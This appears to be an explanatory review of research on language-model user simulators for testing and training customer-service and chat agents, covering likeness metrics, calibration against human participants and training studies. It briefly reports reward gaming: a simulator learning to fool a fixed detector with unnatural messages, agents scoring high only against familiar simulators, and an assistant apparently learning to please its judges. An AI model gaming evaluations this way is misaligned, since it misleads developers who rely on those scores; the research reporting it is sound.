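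The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. It completed more with most of the general-purpose models playing the customer, up to 77.8%. Phan and colleagues reported more than 82% with newer models as customers, so better models don't seem to be closing the gap between simulated customers and people.

Other researchers had fine-tuned four of the models to imitate users or sound human, and the success rate with each was lower than with people. Zhou and colleagues think this was because the models followed their instructions poorly, not because they were more realistic. One of them, UserLM-8B, sometimes began by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

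### How the likeness index works

Zhou and colleagues also built a User-Sim Index (USI), which scores how closely a simulator resembles people from 0 to 100. Four of its six parts describe behaviour: communication style, how the customer gives information, how she asks for or expresses clarification, and how she reacts when something goes wrong. Each part averages several simple measurements, such as the share of turns that contain a polite word. If a measurement is *M* for the simulator and *H* for people, its score is

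$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H} \times 100$$

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's turns were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, for a score of about 48. Only 1.0% of its turns had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, for a score of about 7.

The fifth part is calibration error (ECE). It sorts the tasks into five levels of difficulty and averages the gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers, weighted by the number of tasks at each level. The sixth part, Eval, measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings. The index is the average of all six:

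$$\text{USI} = \frac{D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100(1 - \text{ECE}) + \text{Eval}}{6}$$

When Zhou and colleagues compared the groups of people with one another, the groups scored 92.7, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Stronger models weren't reliably better at playing customers. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, well below the older Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7.

The index combines measures that matter to different degrees. About two-fifths of DeepSeek's 16.7-point shortfall comes from communication style, which includes details such as how often a customer types a dash, and only about 4% comes from calibration error. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's calibration error was 0.081, the same as between human groups, although its overall index was only 60.3. A developer who mainly wants to predict an agent's success rate should therefore look at calibration error directly.

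### Customers who make it easy

In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o gave the same details in full sentences and volunteered that it didn't remember the order number. It later confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in a single message. GPT-4o needed three turns, while the person needed eight.

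Simulated customers also complained less. A person might call a fee ridiculous and ask why the agent can't waive it, whereas a simulator tends to suggest another way forward. GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1% of turns, compared with 8.4% for people, and it did so in ways that helped the agent, such as offering an email address when an order number didn't work. These figures come from matching words and phrases across all turns, so they don't show how customers responded to particular mistakes.

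Campagna and colleagues' simulated users never gave details early, but language models playing users often give them too early. *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar habit in general chat, where real users revealed 56% of their task in the first message and prompted models revealed 70% to 77%. An agent trained with such a model gets little practice with customers who give details only when asked.

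### Why the agent did worse with people

Zhou and colleagues argue that the simulators' cooperative behaviour inflated the agent's success rate. That is plausible, but they didn't change one behaviour at a time, so they can't show which differences mattered.

People may also have misread their instructions. *τ-bench* accepts only one final database state, so a participant who asks for the wrong size of water bottle causes a failure even if the agent does exactly what she asked. Real customers make mistakes too, but not by misreading a task sheet. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) examined 45 failed retail conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers, and blamed the user alone for 62% and 40% of them, respectively.

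Zhou and colleagues tried to remove careless participants. They used GPT-5 to screen each conversation and kept only those where it classified the participant as having followed the instructions and answered the survey responsibly. This probably also removed some people who strayed from the task, so the remaining conversations may contain less off-script behaviour than the participants produced.

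The automatic scoring is another weakness, because it often disagreed with participants about which conversations were successful. Participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that *τ-bench* marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it marked as successes. These figures imply that people counted roughly two-thirds of all conversations as successful, which is close to the automatic 63.6%. A simulated customer's ratings can't easily replace people's. GPT-5.1 rated the agent much higher than people did on human-likeness and higher on willingness to use it again, but slightly lower on whether it had completed the task.

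The study tested only one agent with people, and its participants had no real orders to return. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of the test on simulated users with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, and the ranking of simulators by how closely they resembled people stayed largely the same. They didn't repeat the test with people, so the 14-point gap between people and the most favourable simulator could be quite different with another agent.

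### Errors in both directions

Simulated customers don't always make an agent look better than real people do. Seshadri and colleagues recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 people in most groups. Each person attempted four of 18 retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. The researchers had chosen three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, based on how many of five runs succeeded when GPT-4o also played the customer.

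With American participants, the agent completed 30.8% of the tasks it had never completed in simulation and 39.0% of those it had completed 60% of the time in simulation. These differences partly cancelled out, so the average success rate was 45.2% with people and 50.0% with simulated customers.

Some of this pattern would appear even if simulated customers behaved exactly like people. Seshadri and colleagues used the same five runs both to sort the tasks and to measure simulated success. A task that normally succeeds 20% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing all five runs. It would look impossible in simulation and easier with people, just because those five runs were unlucky. With only three tasks at each level, it's hard to tell how much of the error is real.

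Comparisons between groups of people don't have this problem, because everyone drew from the same set of tasks. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with white Americans who mostly spoke Standard American English and in 39.4% with Black Americans who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after accounting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Since the groups differed in both race and dialect, the study can't separate the effects of the two. The simulated customer was also a worse substitute for the second group, with a calibration error of 20.3 points, compared with 11.7 for the first.

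Among participants aged 18 to 34, success rates in India, Kenya and Nigeria ranged from 43.5% to 46.2%, and the differences between countries weren't statistically significant. Calibration error was 15.6 to 18.9 points, compared with 13.0 for Standard American English speakers in the same age group.

An agent's score also depends on which model simulates the customer. The same agent completed 67.0% of the full set of 115 retail tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Developers comparing two agents' published scores should therefore check that both faced the same simulated customer.

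### Can a simulator still rank agents correctly?

A simulator that overstates every agent's success can still be useful if it puts the agents in the right order. Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?*, tested this with older systems trained on MultiWOZ. They used an agenda-based simulator, then had 100 crowd workers talk to each of five systems:

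| System | Success with simulator | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based policy, separate language-understanding module | 80.9% | 62% |
| End-to-end model | 48.5% | 23% |
| Learned policy, separate language-understanding module | 47.7% | 23% |
| Learned policy, learned state tracker | 40.4% | 14% |
| Rule-based policy, learned state tracker | 27.8% | 27% |

The same system led by a wide margin both in simulation and with people. But the system that did worst in simulation came second with people. The gap between 27% and 23% could easily be chance, though the one between 27% and 14% probably isn't.

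The three systems that learned how to respond each lost more than half of their success rate with people, and the two with rule-based policies lost less. Takanobu and colleagues suggest that the same dialogue data limited both the systems and the simulator, so people's more varied language exposed weaknesses that the simulator couldn't. Five systems are too few to show that learned policies generally lose more. The two columns also measure success differently, because a program scored the simulated dialogues and the workers judged the human ones.

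Within most systems, the correlation between simulated and human results was about 0.5 to 0.6. Takanobu and colleagues concluded that simulated testing was still a reasonable alternative to human testing early in development. That seems right for finding large differences or obvious faults, but simulated testing is much riskier for choosing between two systems whose scores are close.

Zhou and colleagues similarly recommend that developers of current agents compare many agents in simulation, then have people attempt a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain to check whether the ranking holds.

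### Telling the simulator to act more like a person

If simulated customers are too polite and give too much away, an obvious remedy is to ask them not to. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a persona prompt based on their findings. It told the model to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask questions, push back and show frustration after errors. They tested it on 50 tasks:

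| Measure | People | Standard prompt | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite turns | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of words in the first two turns | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Turns that express uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Turns that express emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Turns that change approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Turns with a dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Calibration error | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |
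| Likeness index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The prompt made the model less polite and less eager to give details, but also too uncertain and even less likely to change its approach. Overall, the model behaved less like real users, and the simulated success rates became less accurate. This was one prompt with one model, so a better prompt might work, but making a simulated user more difficult doesn't necessarily make it more realistic.

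Seshadri and colleagues had mixed results too. When they told GPT-4o to use polite phrases sparingly, calibration improved by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and 6.2 points for Indian participants, but worsened by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer a typical name and a city from India improved calibration by 7.9 points for that country. Doing the same for Kenya worsened it by 8.6 points, and for Nigeria it made little difference.

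These small changes are hard to interpret. After the politeness instruction, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level, which the researchers see as evidence of sensitivity to the prompt. But if the system succeeds at a task half the time, two sets of five runs have only about a 25% chance of giving the same number of successes. Repeating the test with the original prompt might also have moved many tasks.

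### Simulators that learn from real users

Another approach is to train the simulator on what real people wrote. *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026) describes a Google dataset of more than 4,000 conversations about buying clothes. Without telling participants, the researchers sent some to a helpful agent and others to one that misread keywords, drifted off topic and returned poor search results. Participants then reported how satisfied or frustrated they had been at each turn.

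This design can test whether a simulator reacts sensibly to an agent unlike any it has seen. The researchers built three simulators from Gemini models. The first had only written instructions, the second also received examples of similar human conversations, and the third was fine-tuned on human conversations. The two with human data became more frustrated with the bad agent and rejected more of its suggestions, even when their data came only from conversations with the helpful agent. The simulator with only instructions remained polite and patient.

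A simulated customer who stays patient with a bad agent is a serious problem for testing, because the agent may make sales that it would lose with real customers. Even with the fine-tuned simulator, a classifier identified nearly all the simulated conversations as artificial, partly because of their perfect grammar and predictable turn-taking.

This seems to conflict with the poor scores of the fine-tuned simulators on *τ-bench*. The likely explanation is that fine-tuning teaches a model how users write but not how to stick to a detailed task. Gul and colleagues measured both abilities on 2,000 tasks drawn from real chatbot conversations. They called a simulated conversation valid if it conveyed at least 80% of the task, ended properly, had no basic faults, and was classified as human by at least one of three automatic detectors. GPT-5.6-Sol, a prompted model, conveyed about 80% of the task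 on average but passed the detectors only 10.2% of the time, and 6.7% of its conversations were valid. The best fine-tuned simulator from earlier work passed 40.9% of the time but conveyed only 60.7% of the task, and 14.1% of its conversations were valid.

Gul and colleagues' own simulator, UserLM-2.0, reached 46.2%. They first fine-tuned it on real user messages, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for conveying the task, ending the conversation at the right time and fooling a detector. When the detector was fixed, the simulator learned within 75 training steps to fool it by writing much longer, unnatural messages in fewer turns. They therefore retrained the detector every 25 steps on the simulator's latest conversations.

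Under the same test, 80.2% of real conversations were valid. UserLM-2.0 produced fewer valid conversations as tasks became more detailed, and only 13% were valid when the task contained seven pieces of information. A *τ-bench* customer often has at least that many details to remember, plus rules about what to accept if her first choice is unavailable. Gul and colleagues trained and tested the simulator only on chat, so it isn't yet a proven replacement for the customer in a booking test.

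### Assistants that differ only in their practice partner

A simulator could be unrealistic and still be good practice. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested this by training copies of the same small assistant, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, with different simulated users. They kept the training method and the two language models that scored the conversations the same. All the main simulators came from the same 14-billion-parameter model:

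- The basic role-playing simulator received a goal and instructions to act as a user.
- The second version began with a real user's opening message and improvised the rest.
- The third version also received a random persona, such as an impatient user.
- The fine-tuned simulator had trained on users' messages from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots.

They then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement. Each participant chose a topic and saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side for at least five turns. The participant picked the better reply each turn, and the conversation continued from that reply.

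| Comparison | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Basic role-playing simulator against the original assistant | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Fine-tuned simulator against the original assistant | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Fine-tuned against basic role-playing simulator | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the basic role-playing simulator brought no measurable benefit with people, while training with the fine-tuned simulator brought a moderate benefit. Nothing else differed between the two trained assistants, so this is strong evidence that the choice of simulator matters. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the choice of simulator made no difference with people, though their test may have been easier.

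The human study included only the simplest role-playing simulator. Suh and colleagues used WildBench to compare the assistants trained with all four simulators. WildBench is a set of 1,024 real chatbot tasks on which language models check each answer against a list of requirements. The assistant trained with the basic simulator won 55.4% of comparisons against the original assistant. The win rate was 59.9% for the version with real opening messages, 61.3% for the version with personas, and 68.4% for the fine-tuned simulator.

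Adding personas raised the win rate by only 1.4 points, so they seem to have helped a little in training, and most of the improvement over the basic version may have come from the real opening messages. This is compatible with the result on *τ-bench*, where the persona prompt made a simulator less like people, because an assistant may benefit from training with a wider range of users even if none of them is quite realistic, while a test has to reproduce what real users would do.

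### What happens with an unfamiliar simulator

Suh and colleagues also tested each assistant with simulators it hadn't trained with. The scores below come from the same two language models that scored the training conversations, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Simulator used for testing | Original assistant | Trained with basic role-play | Trained with personas | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
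| Basic role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on later conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

Testing only with the basic role-playing simulator would have shown almost no difference between the three trained assistants. They differed when tested with the fine-tuned simulators, including one that none of them had encountered before. This resembles the simulator hacking that Zeng and colleagues found, where an agent's high score depended on testing it with a familiar simulated user.

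Cross-simulator evaluation ranked the trained assistants in the same order as the human study, but it overstated the benefit of training with basic role-play. The role-play assistant beat the original by 12 points with both fine-tuned simulators, yet people did not clearly prefer either assistant. The role-play assistant may have learned to produce what the evaluation's two judges rate highly, since the same judges scored it during training.

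A larger simulator helped only when it had learned from real users. Suh and colleagues tried newer models of 14 and 32 billion parameters as the persona simulator, and the assistants trained with them won 60.0% and 63.3% of comparisons with the original on WildBench, not clearly different from the earlier 61.3%. With fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the win rates were 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0%. A larger fine-tuned simulator probably learns more of the variety in real users' messages, whereas a larger role-playing model mostly writes more fluently.

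### A result in favour of role-playing simulators

The main counterexample is *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), whose assistant trained with a role-playing simulator and still did better than comparison assistants in a study with about 200 people. Suh and colleagues based their own human study on its procedure, so a difference in the type of test is unlikely to explain why the results disagree.

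But the training also differed in other ways, including the assistant model and the reward. A good reward might make training useful even when the simulated user is unrealistic. The 50.6% win rate is also consistent with a small benefit, since the interval extends to almost 55%, and role-playing did help on WildBench. *CollabLLM* is therefore good evidence that role-playing simulators can be useful for training. It doesn't show that they are as good as fine-tuned ones, because it didn't include an assistant trained with a simulator that had learned from real users.

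### From writing to booking

These training results may not hold for a booking agent. On WildBench, the fine-tuned simulator's advantage over basic role-play was largest in creative writing, where the assistant trained with it satisfied 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements. In maths and coding, the difference wasn't significant. Suh and colleagues suggest that success there depends mainly on solving the problem, not on the conversation. Booking is in between, since there is a correct result but the agent has to learn it from the customer.

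A simulator that leaves out details is also a bigger problem in booking than in writing tasks. Suh and colleagues' simulator was the earlier fine-tuned one that conveyed only 60.7% of its task in Gul and colleagues' test. If it omits a detail about a blog post, the assistant can still write a good post. But if a simulated customer never mentions that she wants the refund on a different card, the agent fails however well it behaves, and training penalises it for the simulator's mistake. Bao and colleagues found no reliable benefit from training booking agents with customers whose replies had missing sentences, so there is little reason to expect such omissions to be useful practice.

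Phan and colleagues' results with MIMESIS are more encouraging because they include customer service, but all the users in their tests were language models. A direct answer would require training booking agents with different simulators, then testing the agents with people.

### Two uses for real conversations

A developer with real conversations can use them to train the simulator or label them to train the agent. Training the simulator avoids hand labelling, because the model learns to predict the user's next message, but it usually needs many more conversations. Gul and colleagues started with about 199,000 after filtering, while Campagna and colleagues labelled 168. *ConvApparel* used a little over 4,000 in a single domain, which is more realistic for a company, but didn't train an agent with the resulting simulator. Gul and colleagues also warn that a simulator trained on private conversations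 might repeat personal information.

A trained simulator is attractive mainly because it could supply many more examples of rare behaviour. Campagna and colleagues' 168 dialogues probably contained only about five abandoned transactions. A simulator that reproduced that rate would provide about 300 in 10,000 dialogues of six turns each, in varied wording and at different points in the booking. It could do this only if it had been trained on enough real examples and its instructions allowed it to abandon the task, which *τ-bench* instructions generally don't.

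Labels show the agent the correct response when a user abandons a booking, which the simulator can't do. An agent that practises with a simulated user learns this response only if it is rewarded for not making the booking. The usual reward would penalise it for respecting the user's change of mind.

For rare behaviour with a clear right answer, a small labelled set is probably the better first step, especially for a parser that needs exact formal output. Using real conversations to train a simulator seems more valuable when the problem is broader, such as when an agent has been trained only on polite customers who write in full sentences. Nobody has compared the two approaches at equal cost. A fair comparison would need a separate set of human conversations for testing, because a simulator trained on the test conversations would give its agent an advantage.
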